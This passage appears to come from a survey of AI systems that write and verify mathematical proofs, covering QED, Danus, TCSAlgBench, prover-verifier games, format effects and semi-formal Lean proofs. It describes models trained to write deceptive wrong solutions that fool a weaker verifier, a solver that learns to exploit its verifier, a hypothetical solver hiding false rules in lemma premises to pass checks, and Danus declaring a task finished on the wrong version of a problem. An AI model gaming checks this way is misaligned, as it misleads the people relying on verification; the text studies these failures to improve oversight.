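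The two experts who read Aletheia's solutions accepted both. Sun explains that people in the field assume positive diagonal entries, because typical kernels have them. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, for example, the similarity of a point to itself is always 1. In the solution that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Tamara Kolda, who set the problem, avoids the difficulty by adding a positive constant to the diagonal. The agent had found a real omission, but a single sentence would repair it, so the proof still meets the standard of "publishable after minor revisions".

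Problem 7 raises the same difficulty in a more abstract setting. It concerns "a real semi-simple group", a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists usually assume that such a group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, but the general definition does not require this. The assumption matters for proofs that pass to a smaller group without torsion, as Weinberger's own solution does. In a group without torsion, no element except the identity gives the identity when multiplied by itself any number of times. A standard theorem guarantees such a smaller group for finitely generated groups of matrices, but it does not cover groups that are not linear. Weinberger writes "linear semisimple group" in the comments on failed attempts, but the question omits the word "linear".

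The agent refused to add the assumption on its own and rejected 7B in all three runs. In the run described earlier, Sun supplied the assumption together with a sketch of a reference solution, and the agent verified the proof. It is therefore unclear whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

The second look does not solve this problem. Under its rules, the agent must withdraw an objection that rests only on an unstated convention, but the step is then marked open again. The agent still cannot close the step without the convention, so it rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

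Letting the agent assume whatever seems customary would be risky. The false rule about Euler characteristics also looks like a standard fact, and a model that readily assumes such facts would probably accept 7A. Sun suggests that the agent should ask a human expert about ambiguities of this kind. The ledger would keep the question short, so a specialist could confirm that the groups in Problem 7 are linear, or that the diagonal entries in Problem 10 are positive, without reading the rest of the proof.

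## Building the structure while the proof is written

Sun's agent has to work out which facts each step depends on, because the proofs it reads rarely list them. The solver could supply that list more easily, since it chose the steps, and two systems from 2026 require it to. QED makes the solver declare how its proof divides into subgoals, and Danus builds a proof from lemmas that a verifier has accepted one by one. In both systems the structure also helps the solver search for a proof, so solving an open problem does not by itself show that the structure improves checking.

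### Declaring a tree of subgoals

Under the rules in *QED*, every proof must include a tree with the theorem at its root. Wherever the tree branches, the solver is claiming that the subgoals below are enough to establish the goal above. For the earlier faulty proof about 24, the tree might look like this:

```
GOAL.  24 divides n³ − 4n for every even n.
       Reduction: subgoals 1 and 2 are enough.

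  SUBGOAL 1.  4 divides n³ − 4n for every even n.
              Resolved in paragraph 1.

  SUBGOAL 2.  6 divides n³ − 4n for every even n.
              Resolved in paragraph 2.
```

Both subgoals are true and the tree has the right form, but the reduction is invalid. A verifier can find this error without reading either paragraph.

The solver must also tag every hard step, meaning any original step that is not routine. Inside the tag, it must write out every bound and every case, without words such as "clearly". The verifier objects if a hard step has no tag or a routine step has one. This rule is meant to prevent the solver from hurrying past the difficult parts, a habit seen in First Proof.

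A separate verifier, which sees the proof but not the solver's reasoning, then works through six phases:

1. **Statement.** The proof fails if it changes a quantifier, adds an assumption or weakens the conclusion of the original problem.
2. **Completeness.** The proof must deal with every part of the problem and contain an argument, not just a sketch or a survey of the literature.
3. **Citations.** The link must work, and the title and authors must match. The source must contain the quoted statement, word for word, at the place given. The proof must also satisfy the conditions of the cited result.
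4. **Tree.** Every subgoal must be attached to the tree, with no circles. Each reduction must be valid, and the proof must resolve every subgoal. The conditions of a cited theorem count as subgoals too, like the continuity step in Lamport's example.
5. **Extra rules.** The user can add requirements.
6. **Details.** The verifier goes through the proof assertion by assertion and marks each one as pass, fail or uncertain. It also confirms that each resolved subgoal points to a real part of the proof.

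The sixth phase takes the most computation and runs only if the proof passes the other five. QED's developers had found that a single agent given all these duties spread its attention too thinly and missed serious problems.

The first phase can only compare the proof with the problem as written. In one project, experts asked QED for a weight function, an auxiliary function used in estimates for the wave equation. Its first answer met all the stated constraints but was a degenerate case they had not meant to allow, so they had to tighten the question and run the system again.

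### Revising the proof or the plan

For harder problems, QED adds a planning agent that lists intermediate claims and the dependencies between them. Each claim must be a precise mathematical statement, so "show that the function grows slowly" is too vague. The solver then writes a complete proof based on this plan, and the verifier also checks that the proof follows it.

If the proof fails, an agent called the regulator decides how much of the work to keep.

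| Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound, but the proof contains errors | The solver revises the proof |
| The plan has a gap | The planner revises the plan, and the solver writes a new proof |
| The whole approach is wrong | The planner starts again |

The faulty proof about 24 needs a revised plan rather than new wording, because divisibility by 4 and 6 does not imply divisibility by 24. Changing the first subgoal to "8 divides n³ − 4n" repairs the proof.

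Each kind of retry has a limit. If the user allows three proofs for each version of a plan, two versions of each plan and three plans, the system stops after at most 18 proofs. The developers introduced these levels of retry because models tended to switch strategies at the first difficult step without finishing any of them.

### QED's results

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects for which they knew of no published solution. QED solved five without mathematical hints: two in probability and one each in algebraic geometry, fluid dynamics and inverse problems. Each solution cost between about $50 and $1,000. The experts considered three of the results comparable to papers in established specialist journals. The algebraic geometer already had an unreleased proof, and QED's proof was different.

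The verifier accepted the first proof of the algebraic geometry result, but the two probability problems took more attempts. One, about a random walk on a tree, needed a second plan written from scratch, and the other went through two versions of its plan and five of its proof.

With GPT-5.5 as verifier, QED assessed 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and the experts agreed with every acceptance. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, a run of 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about 5% of the time. The 17 are probably not independent, since the fluid dynamics project alone involved about a dozen separate statements. The experts did not review the 197 rejected candidates, so the rate of false rejections is unknown.

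The developers reran the system on the two probability problems with some parts removed, to see which parts mattered. GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to produce a complete proof in five direct attempts at each problem.

| Part removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Citation format | The solver misstated a theorem in some attempts and barely explained its use in others |
| Citation check | One attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes |
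| Tags for key steps | The solver proved the easier lower bound and only sketched the harder upper bound |
| Planning stage | The solver kept changing its strategy and solved neither problem |

These observations come from a few runs on problems chosen because the full system had solved them. They make a reasonable case for planning. But the developers did not test removing the subgoal tree, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tree helps the verifier. The closest evidence is that Barkallah and colleagues' judge did better with a modular rewrite, but in that study the solver had not supplied the structure.

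### Admitting one claim at a time

Danus, released in July 2026, has no complete proof to check until late in the process. Dang and colleagues' pipeline turns gaps into lemmas after an attempt has failed, whereas Danus works with lemmas from the start. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe the procedure:

1. A main agent gives each of three to nine workers a direction, such as a lemma to prove, a counterexample to look for or a small example to work out.
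2. A worker submits one statement with its proof and the identifiers of the earlier results it uses.
3. A new instance of the verifier checks the submission. It remembers nothing from earlier checks, but it can look up the results that the proof cites.
4. If the verifier objects, the worker revises and resubmits. If it accepts, the statement and its proof enter a shared fact graph, and every worker can use the statement without proving it again.
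5. The search ends when the target theorem, or its refutation, is a fact in the graph.

Plans, dead ends and counterexamples go into a separate memory that does not count as established mathematics. The main agent plans the search but cannot add facts. The software enforces this by giving only the workers the tool for submitting a fact, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a later account by one of Danus's developers.

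If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything that depends on it, directly or through other facts. This happened in one of Liu and colleagues' six case studies, where a proof about singularities relied on a reference with an incorrect definition of "nilpotent". Human experts noticed the problem in the finished manuscript. Danus removed 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the affected part of the argument. The final graph still contained 687 facts.

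References are the weak point in this design, because the verifier treats cited sources as correct. In another case study, Danus reported that it could not settle the three-dimensional case of a theorem. It had misread the condition "dimension ≥ 3" in a PDF as "dimension > 3". Danus completed the proof after a human pointed out the error.

### The fact graph for one theorem

The largest case study is about matroids. A matroid that comes from vectors has an associated geometric space, whose tangent bundle describes the possible directions of movement at each point. Many matroids do not come from vectors and have no such space. The task was to define a substitute for the tangent bundle, called a tangent class, for all matroids without loops, and prove that it has three expected properties. Ronnie Cheng had solved the problem but had not yet posted the solution, so the team could test Danus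 without giving it access to the answer.

*Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) reproduces the paper that Danus wrote and includes a record of the run. Seven workers searched for about five days during that run.

| Feature of the run | Number |
|---|---|
| Facts in the graph | 3,157 |
| Dependencies between facts | 8,616 |
| Facts in the longest chain | 54 |
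| Facts that support the final theorem | 664 |
| Supporting facts stated explicitly in the paper | 35 |

The other 2,493 facts were by-products of the search. They include 849 auxiliary results and trial calculations, 587 results from approaches not used in the final proof, 562 conditional results that never became part of a complete argument, and 229 valid alternative proofs. Liu later put the number of facts needed for the theorem at 499. The earlier, higher count may differ because it also covers results on an easier version of the problem that the paper proves in full.

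Danus's predecessor, Rethlas, kept the entire argument in a single document called a blueprint, which one solver edited and a verifier checked. Liu and colleagues dropped the shared document because an agent that needed only the statement of a lemma still had to take the whole accumulated proof as input, and because several agents could not edit one file without interfering with each other. With a fact graph, a worker loads only the statements it needs and reads a proof only if the technique would be useful.

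A theorem that rests on 664 facts needs an extremely reliable verifier. If one accepted fact in a thousand is flawed, independently of the others, the chance that all 664 are sound is only about 51%. With one flawed fact in ten thousand, it is 94%. A flawed proof does less damage if the statement is true anyway, but later workers have no reason to recheck it.

Liu and colleagues saw only a few verifier errors across their experiments, most of which came from the cited literature. But human experts found these errors by reading the finished papers, and most of the 664 facts never appear in the matroid paper, so the error rate inside the graph is uncertain. Liu and colleagues list occasional false acceptances among Danus's limitations and warn that with a weak verifier, false lemmas pile up and ruin the run.

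Checking every fact also did not ensure that Danus answered the intended question. The problem has an integral version, in which the coefficients are whole numbers, and a weaker rational version that allows fractions. The prompt used the same symbol for both. Danus proved the rational version, wrote a paper and declared the task finished. After the humans pointed out the difference, it proved the integral version. A word-by-word comparison like QED's might also have missed the difference, because the ambiguity was in the prompt.

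### How correct facts become a faulty paper

Cheng and Liu note that the most faithful paper would list the hundreds of supporting facts in order, but almost nobody could read it. The main agent therefore selects, rearranges and shortens them. Liu and colleagues found that this rewriting introduces errors at a much higher rate than they occur in the graph. It adds new mathematics that the verifier has not checked, including shortened proofs, reductions that begin "it suffices to show", and sentences linking two facts whose statements almost fit together.

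Suppose a graph contains three verified facts about every even number n: 8 divides n³ − 4n, 3 divides n³ − 4n, and therefore 24 divides n³ − 4n. When shortening the proof, a main agent might write, "This number is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 24." The graph is sound and every divisibility claim in the sentence is true, but the written proof is wrong because a number divisible by 4 and by 6 need not be divisible by 24.

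Similarly, in the case study with the misread PDF, the first draft of the paper misstated a key lemma, although the facts behind it were correct. Danus sends every finished draft back through the verifier, which rejected this one, and the main agent corrected the text. If a paper is too long for one check, the main agent divides it into self-contained parts. Each part leads to one main result and states the earlier results it relies on, so the verifier is again checking a set of modules.

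The second check can miss errors. It covered the matroid paper section by section, but Cheng and Liu found that the final text treats one lemma as proved without a valid argument. The lemma is true and has a short proof, and they judged the rest of the paper correct. They also found the paper hard to read because it skips intermediate steps and introduces concepts without enough explanation. Its last section proves a "closeout certificate" that only collects results from earlier sections.

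Liu and colleagues report that experts typically needed a week or two to check a paper the system had produced in a day or two. A reader who doubts a step in a Danus paper cannot open a lower level of the proof, as they could in Lamport's format, even if the graph contains a full proof of that step.

Danus's successor, Pharos, checks the writing in smaller units. One agent writes each section and revises it with its own verifier, and another verifier then reads the whole paper. Pharos also uses fewer and larger facts, because it runs on the stronger GPT-6 Astra. According to Liu, its workers spend one or two hours on a fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. In one algebraic geometry run, Pharos produced 273 facts and used only four in the final proof. With four facts instead of 664, there are far fewer connections between facts to get wrong, but each fact is harder to check, and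 an objection to a large fact locates the error less precisely.

### Testing decomposition on 398 theorems

QED's developers and the Danus team had experts read the results but tested their designs on only a few problems. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) ran a larger comparison. They collected 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two theoretical computer science conferences. The solver receives a theorem, the definitions it needs and earlier literature, but none of the lemmas from the paper that proved it.

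The team ran GPT-5.5 in four ways, with the same limits on the number of model calls:

- **Discussion:** the solver revises a whole proof in response to a verifier.
- **Single decomposition:** the model splits the theorem into lemmas, proves them and combines the results. If this fails, it tries a different split.
- **Tree search:** the model can split lemmas further, and uses estimates of their difficulty and promise to choose what to work on next.
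- **Planning:** the model draws up a graph of lemmas and revises it after a failure.

A decomposition can have the right form and still be useless, for example if one lemma restates the theorem. The instructions therefore require every subgoal to be weaker than the theorem and forbid extra assumptions that give away the difficult part. A solver also may not use a subgoal as a known fact before proving it.

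Each method must deliver one complete proof in ordinary prose, and none of this structure counts towards the score. A further step organizes the proof and checks the results it cites against their sources. GPT-5.5 then judges the rewritten proof in three calls, each given only the proof and the problem, and the proof passes if at least two accept it. The judges follow most of QED's phases, omitting the fourth. They also check that the assembled parts fit together, with consistent notation, sound transitions and no references to missing lemmas. A proof can therefore fail even if the search accepted every lemma in it, which is sensible given what happened to Danus's first drafts.

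The table shows how many of the 398 theorems each method proved, according to these judges. The token counts are averages per theorem per run, from a sample of ten theorems.

| Method | Proved in one run | Proved in at least one of five runs | Input tokens, millions | Output tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 60 | 84 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Single decomposition | 73 | 93 | 25.6 | 3.9 |
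| Tree search | 77 | 96 | 27.4 | 3.9 |
| Planning | 72 | 101 | 60.4 | 9.0 |

Single decomposition proved 13 more theorems than discussion in one run and nine more over five runs. The gain is modest, and the comparison gave decomposition an advantage. Both methods had the same limit on calls, but a decomposition run used about twice as many input tokens as a discussion run and four times as many output tokens. Five discussion runs used about as much input as one planning run and little more than half the output, and they proved 84 theorems to its 72. Counting successes over five runs assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded, but with a good verifier, several separate attempts may be a better use of computation than one elaborate plan.

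The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the same proofs, the five-run total for discussion fell from 84 to 72 and the total for single decomposition rose from 93 to 96, so single decomposition's lead grew from 9 theorems to 24. Tree search fell from 96 to 84, which moved it from slightly ahead of single decomposition to behind it. One team member read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, but all ten came from discussion runs, so it is still unclear whether the judges are equally reliable on proofs assembled from lemmas.

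The closest thing to a controlled test of Danus is the matroid problem, which the team also gave to Rethlas. Both systems used the same worker and verifier models and received the same prompt. Rethlas failed three times, partly because it confused the integral and rational versions and other closely related notions, while Danus succeeded on its only run. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organizes the work. But Danus also had seven workers, five days, a main agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro. And if the two systems were equally good and only one of the four runs succeeded, there would be a one in four chance that the successful run was Danus's.

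## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

QED and Danus get structured solutions by giving the solver rules. Developers can also train a solver to write clearly enough that a less capable reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Most experiments with such training use school mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

### A game with an adversary

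Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and we want to find its original price. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives the right answer, $50. Adding 20% to the sale price gives $48, which is wrong but sounds just as reasonable. A checker that judges solutions by how reasonable they sound will accept both.

A prover-verifier game trains the checker to do better and trains solvers against it at the same time ("prover" is another word for solver). It has three roles:

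- A helpful solver earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- A sneaky solver earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, usually a much smaller model, learns to tell the two apart.

Once the verifier has learned to give the $48 solution a low score, the helpful solver does better if it states that the discount was 20% of the original price.

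Training succeeds if the verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if it accepts the helpful solver's correct solutions. It is sound if it rejects every wrong solution, including those that a solver of the same kind writes to fool it.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They took the idea from complexity theory, which studies what a limited verifier can learn from a powerful but untrusted prover. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid was red or blue, but it could look at only part of the grid. The prover always argued for the same color and told the verifier where to look. When the plus sign was that color, the prover learned to send the sign's position. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most misleading patch, and the verifier learned to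 reject that patch.

To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them, because training without an adversary had never rewarded it for checking.

The verifier must also commit to a rule before the prover chooses its messages and before the problem is revealed. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because informative ones would also help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier chooses its rule after the problem is revealed, it can choose the right answer and ignore the prover.

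### The price of legibility

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game at OpenAI to models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school word problems. For comparison, they first trained a solver only to get the answer right. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model had written before this training.

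In the game, one model played both the helpful and the sneaky solver, depending on its prompt. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier trained on solutions from the original model and the solvers of earlier rounds, half of them wrong. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
2. The solver started again from its original state and trained against this verifier. A solution that scored below the average for its problem and role earned a fixed penalty. One that scored above average earned its score if it fitted the role, and lost that amount if it did not.

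Over the rounds, the sneaky solver needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the checker, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, the only mistake was translating one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The helpful solver became more accurate, and by the end the contractors judged its solutions as reliably as those of the original model. Although the training never used human judgments, writing for a small model also made the text easier for people to follow. The contractors also found the sneaky solver's later work harder to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

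The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solvers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the solver, the solver did well but wrote illegibly, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Poor tuning may explain part of this, and a sneaky solver may also find it easy to predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

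Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role or checking its answer. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. The solver learned to exploit the verifier, a failure similar to the cognitive wells that Dang and colleagues describe in solving loops. Repeated rounds made some verifiers more robust, but the accuracy of human judges did not change significantly.

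Even in the successful version, the helpful solver remained less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the other. A likely cause is that the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an argument for the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore thought their measurement might be too pessimistic, and suggested that a second model could turn the working into a readable solution.

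### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee carried out this suggestion. They trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to restate its solutions. In this decoupled game, a faithful translator tries to argue convincingly for whatever answer the solver gave, and a sneaky translator tries to do the same for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator is also given the right answer so that it can avoid it.

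Write t for a faithful translation and t′ for a sneaky one. The verifier gives each text a score v between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if a text's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if its final answer matches the solver's. The objectives, averaged over all problems, are:

```
Verifier minimizes:      ½ [ loss(v(t), c(t))  +  loss(v(t′), c(t′)) ]
Translators maximize:    ½ [ r(v(t), f(t))     +  r(v(t′), 1 − c(t′)) ]
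```

The loss is zero only if the score equals the label. The reward r is higher for any text that fits its role than for any text that does not, and among texts that fit, it increases with the score.

Kirchner and colleagues defined completeness so that the helpful solver also had to be right every time. Kim and Lee separate correctness from checkability by requiring only that the verifier accept correct solutions, since a solver can write checkable solutions to some problems and still fail on others.

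They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound. As in Anil and colleagues' version, the verifier commits first and the translators respond as well as they can. To see why an equilibrium has these properties, start from the fact that a perfect verifier, which scores every correct text 1 and every wrong one 0, has zero loss. The verifier will settle for nothing worse. The rest follows by contradiction:

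- **Faithfulness.** If the faithful translator changed an answer, it could earn more by changing it back.
- **Completeness.** If the verifier gave a correct translation less than 1, its loss would be above zero.
- **Soundness.** If some wrong text would score above 0, the sneaky translator could earn more by switching to it.

The theorem's weak point is that it assumes a perfect verifier. A verifier that could classify every possible text could in effect answer every problem, so it wouldn't need a readable solution. Legibility is useful because real verifiers are limited. The theorem shows that the objectives don't reward the wrong behavior, but not that a small verifier will lead the translator to write more clearly.

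The reward in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. If the solver's answer is wrong and the faithful translation scores above average, the translator loses reward in proportion to the score, which should discourage it from making wrong answers persuasive. But it loses even more if the score is below average, so the incentive is inconsistent.

### What the translation keeps

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

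| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| The same solver's solutions after translation | 56.9 |
| Undivided game, in which one model solves and convinces | 22.3 |

Translation barely reduced accuracy, but this was nearly guaranteed because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time.

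The 22.3% is also a doubtful measure of the undivided game. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version, which used much weaker models than Kirchner and colleagues did, and a different loss function, reward and training algorithm. They stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky solver could no longer catch up with the helpful one, but ran the decoupled game for eight. Their solver in the undivided game also could not reason before writing for the verifier, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of the tax. If so, letting the model think first might remove much of the loss without a separate translator.

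The main question is whether translation made the solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee had no human readers judge them, and report only that they became shorter and more structured. One of their examples suggests that shorter can be worse. In this problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. The first translation, from before any translator training, keeps that sum. The translation from round 8 runs roughly like this:

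> Yesterday, 42 books. Today, 3 × 42 = 126 books. Answer: 168.

The text no longer includes the addition that answers the question. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps and ends with "Answer: 126 books". A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which translation is which. Under Kim and Lee's measure, the first text counts as perfectly faithful because its final answer matches the solver's.

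Such a measure would be useless for a proof, because the last line is the statement to be proved, and a translator that drops or repairs a step will still end with it. A decoupled game for proofs would need something like Barkallah and colleagues' faithfulness check in the reward, and the translator would then be trained against that check too.

### Whether a required format costs accuracy

Other experiments separate solving from presentation without training, by having a model answer in a fixed format and measuring how often it is right. The usual formats are JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a labeled field, and markup languages such as XML and LaTeX.

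Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Requiring a format led to a statistically significant loss in performance in 72 of 144 comparisons and a significant gain in four. Mathematics was affected most, with significant losses in 40 of 48 comparisons. Many systems enforce a format by blocking any word that would break it, and earlier researchers had blamed this blocking for the loss. Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format and nothing was blocked.

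They then let each model answer freely and had it reformat the answer in a second call. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on competition mathematics changed compared with a free answer.

| Model | Format while solving | Format afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −7 | +2 |
| Qwen3 8B | −8 | −1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −7 | +1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 |

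Formatting the answer afterwards, in a second call, removes almost all of the loss. Several results are better than those for free-form answers, so the second call probably also helps in other ways, such as giving the model another chance to notice a mistake. Letting the model think privately before giving a single formatted answer worked about as well on mathematics, but it made some of the logic results worse.

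Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that such models appear unaffected only because the tests are too easy for them. Fan uses a more demanding format, in which the model must fill in separate fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps with a check of each, and the answer. The table gives the percentage correct on 100 hard competition problems.

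| Model | Free answer | Format while solving | Format afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 92 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 54 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 42 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 37 | 57 |

The length limit explains most of Haiku's collapse, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. Nearly half of its formatted answers hit the limit before they were finished. With four times the limit, Haiku reached 84%, within five points of its free-form answers. It also lost nothing with a simpler format that had a single field for the reasoning. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and still lost over 20 points, so the format did interfere with that model's reasoning.

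Sonnet's result is less reliable than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the formatted test, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in how the provider runs the model. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but a difference of that size could be chance. Private reasoning reduced the drop to 2.3 points. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

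Some kinds of structure improve reasoning. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tested whether models can work out which causal claims follow from a set of facts. Before answering, the model had to write a summary of the causal graph showing which directions of cause and effect the facts settle. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score on "yes" answers from 77.5 with an ordinary prompt to 86.5. A version that worked through the problem in prose over two turns scored only 67.6. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok did better on logic puzzles when the format made them fill in a reasoning field.

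These results are consistent with each other if a format's effect depends on what its fields require the model to write. Brackets and labels give the model more to keep track of without improving the argument, whereas a causal graph is a useful intermediate result. A list of the premises in force at each step of a proof might be one too. But all these tests score short answers, so they do not show whether a format makes a model write worse proofs.

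### Writing pseudo-formal proofs directly

Barkallah and colleagues propose training solvers to write pseudo-formal proofs from the start, instead of translating their proofs afterwards. They expect this to be only a "small additional burden", much easier than finding a correct proof, but they have not tested it. Writing in modules from the start would remove the need for rewriting and faithfulness checks, and no translator could repair or damage the original proof.

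The size of the burden probably depends on the model. A pseudo-formal proof is closer to Fan's demanding format than to the simple one, because every module has several required parts. It is also longer than ordinary prose, and length alone caused most of Haiku's loss. The evidence gives little reason to expect a large loss for a strong model with enough room to reason first.

The nearest experiment uses logic puzzles. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to analyze a puzzle freely and then write a proof in small steps. In each step, the model names the earlier statements it uses, the conclusion and the rule of logic that connects them. An automatic solver looks for a situation in which the named statements are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the step is valid, and later steps may build on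 it.

In one example, a model reasons that Alex has no access to a system because Alex is not a manager. The solver would find a counterexample, because engineers also have access. A valid step earns a reward of 1 if it uses the right rule and makes progress, and 0.3 otherwise. An invalid step earns 0.1, and a malformed one earns nothing. The reward for a correct answer goes only to the steps the answer depends on, so padding earns none of it.

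Zhang and colleagues report that this training raised answer accuracy on three sets of puzzles with all four models they tried, so structure and accuracy can improve together. But these puzzles state their premises in formal logic, which lets a program check whether each step is valid. In a pseudo-formal proof, a language model has to judge each step, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A solver in training would find those mistakes. For example, it could learn to move a false rule, such as "a number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24", into the premises of a lemma. The lemma would then pass its own check, and only the check of the module that uses it could expose the problem. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as such proofs passed more often during training.

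Training also needs a way to decide which proofs are correct, since there is no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one option, a verifier trained on proofs with known scores to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. A verifier like this could supply the correctness labels, but it is another fallible model, and if it accepts a flawed proof, the solver gets credit as if the proof were correct.

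A fair test would start from one base model and give each version the same amount of training and the same room to reason:

| Version | How it writes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary proofs | The baseline |
| B | Ordinary proofs, which a separate model translates | The effect of translation |
| C | Reasons freely, then writes modules | Whether the solver structures its own proof better than a translator does |
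| D | Writes modules from the first line | The cost of structure during the search |

Experts would have to decide which proofs are correct, because an automatic judge may overrate the accuracy of proofs in the tidier format. The share of problems with a correct proof would then show the legibility tax. The test would also need to record the checker's false acceptances and false rejections for each version, the number of tokens, and the time human readers take to find a known error. The false acceptances should include flawed proofs from a solver trained to fool the checker, as in Anil and colleagues' experiment with the frozen verifier. Otherwise a format could look safe only because no solver had been trained to exploit it.

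Such a test would have to be fairly large. When Fan tested Opus 4.7, the free and formatted answers differed in correctness on 13 of 133 problems. At that rate, a test needs about 300 problems to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point loss. First Proof releases only ten problems at a time, so the test would have to use olympiad problems or theorems from published papers. The experts would have to read more than a thousand proofs.

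## Pairing sentences with formal steps

Zhang and colleagues' puzzles were already in formal logic, but an ordinary proof must be translated before a program can check it. In semi-formal output, a model writes a piece of formal code beside each sentence. A proof assistant checks the code, and a reader can trace an error in a line of code to one sentence.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues print a small example, shortened here. The theorem is that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t.

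| Sentence | Lean step |
|---|---|
| The square of a real number is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0. | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding the square gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1. | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t². | `linarith [h1]` |

The word `have` introduces and names a claim, and `sq_nonneg` is the library's theorem that squares are never negative. The other commands are tactics, small programs that carry out part of a proof. `ring` verifies algebraic identities, `rw` replaces an expression with an equal one, and `linarith` combines inequalities. If the second sentence had −t in place of −2t, `ring` would fail on that line.

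Lean could also prove the theorem in one line, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (t - 1)]`. That proof is just as valid, but it wouldn't check the expansion or the rearrangement in the text. The hard part of pairing sentences with formal steps is making sure the code matches the sentences.

### One sentence at a time

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence of a proof as a separate claim to verify in Isabelle, another proof assistant. A language model translates the next sentence, with the theorem and the verified steps as context, and Isabelle checks the translation. The program adds the step to the proof if it passes; otherwise it discards only that step and the model tries again. The user can also rewrite the sentence, or put it on hold and continue as if it were true.

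Earlier systems translated the entire proof at once, so an error in one line could make the whole attempt fail. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with correct solutions, using the small open model Llama 3 8B for both. The times are averages over the solutions that passed.

| | Whole solution at once | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in one attempt | 5.3% | 6.1% |
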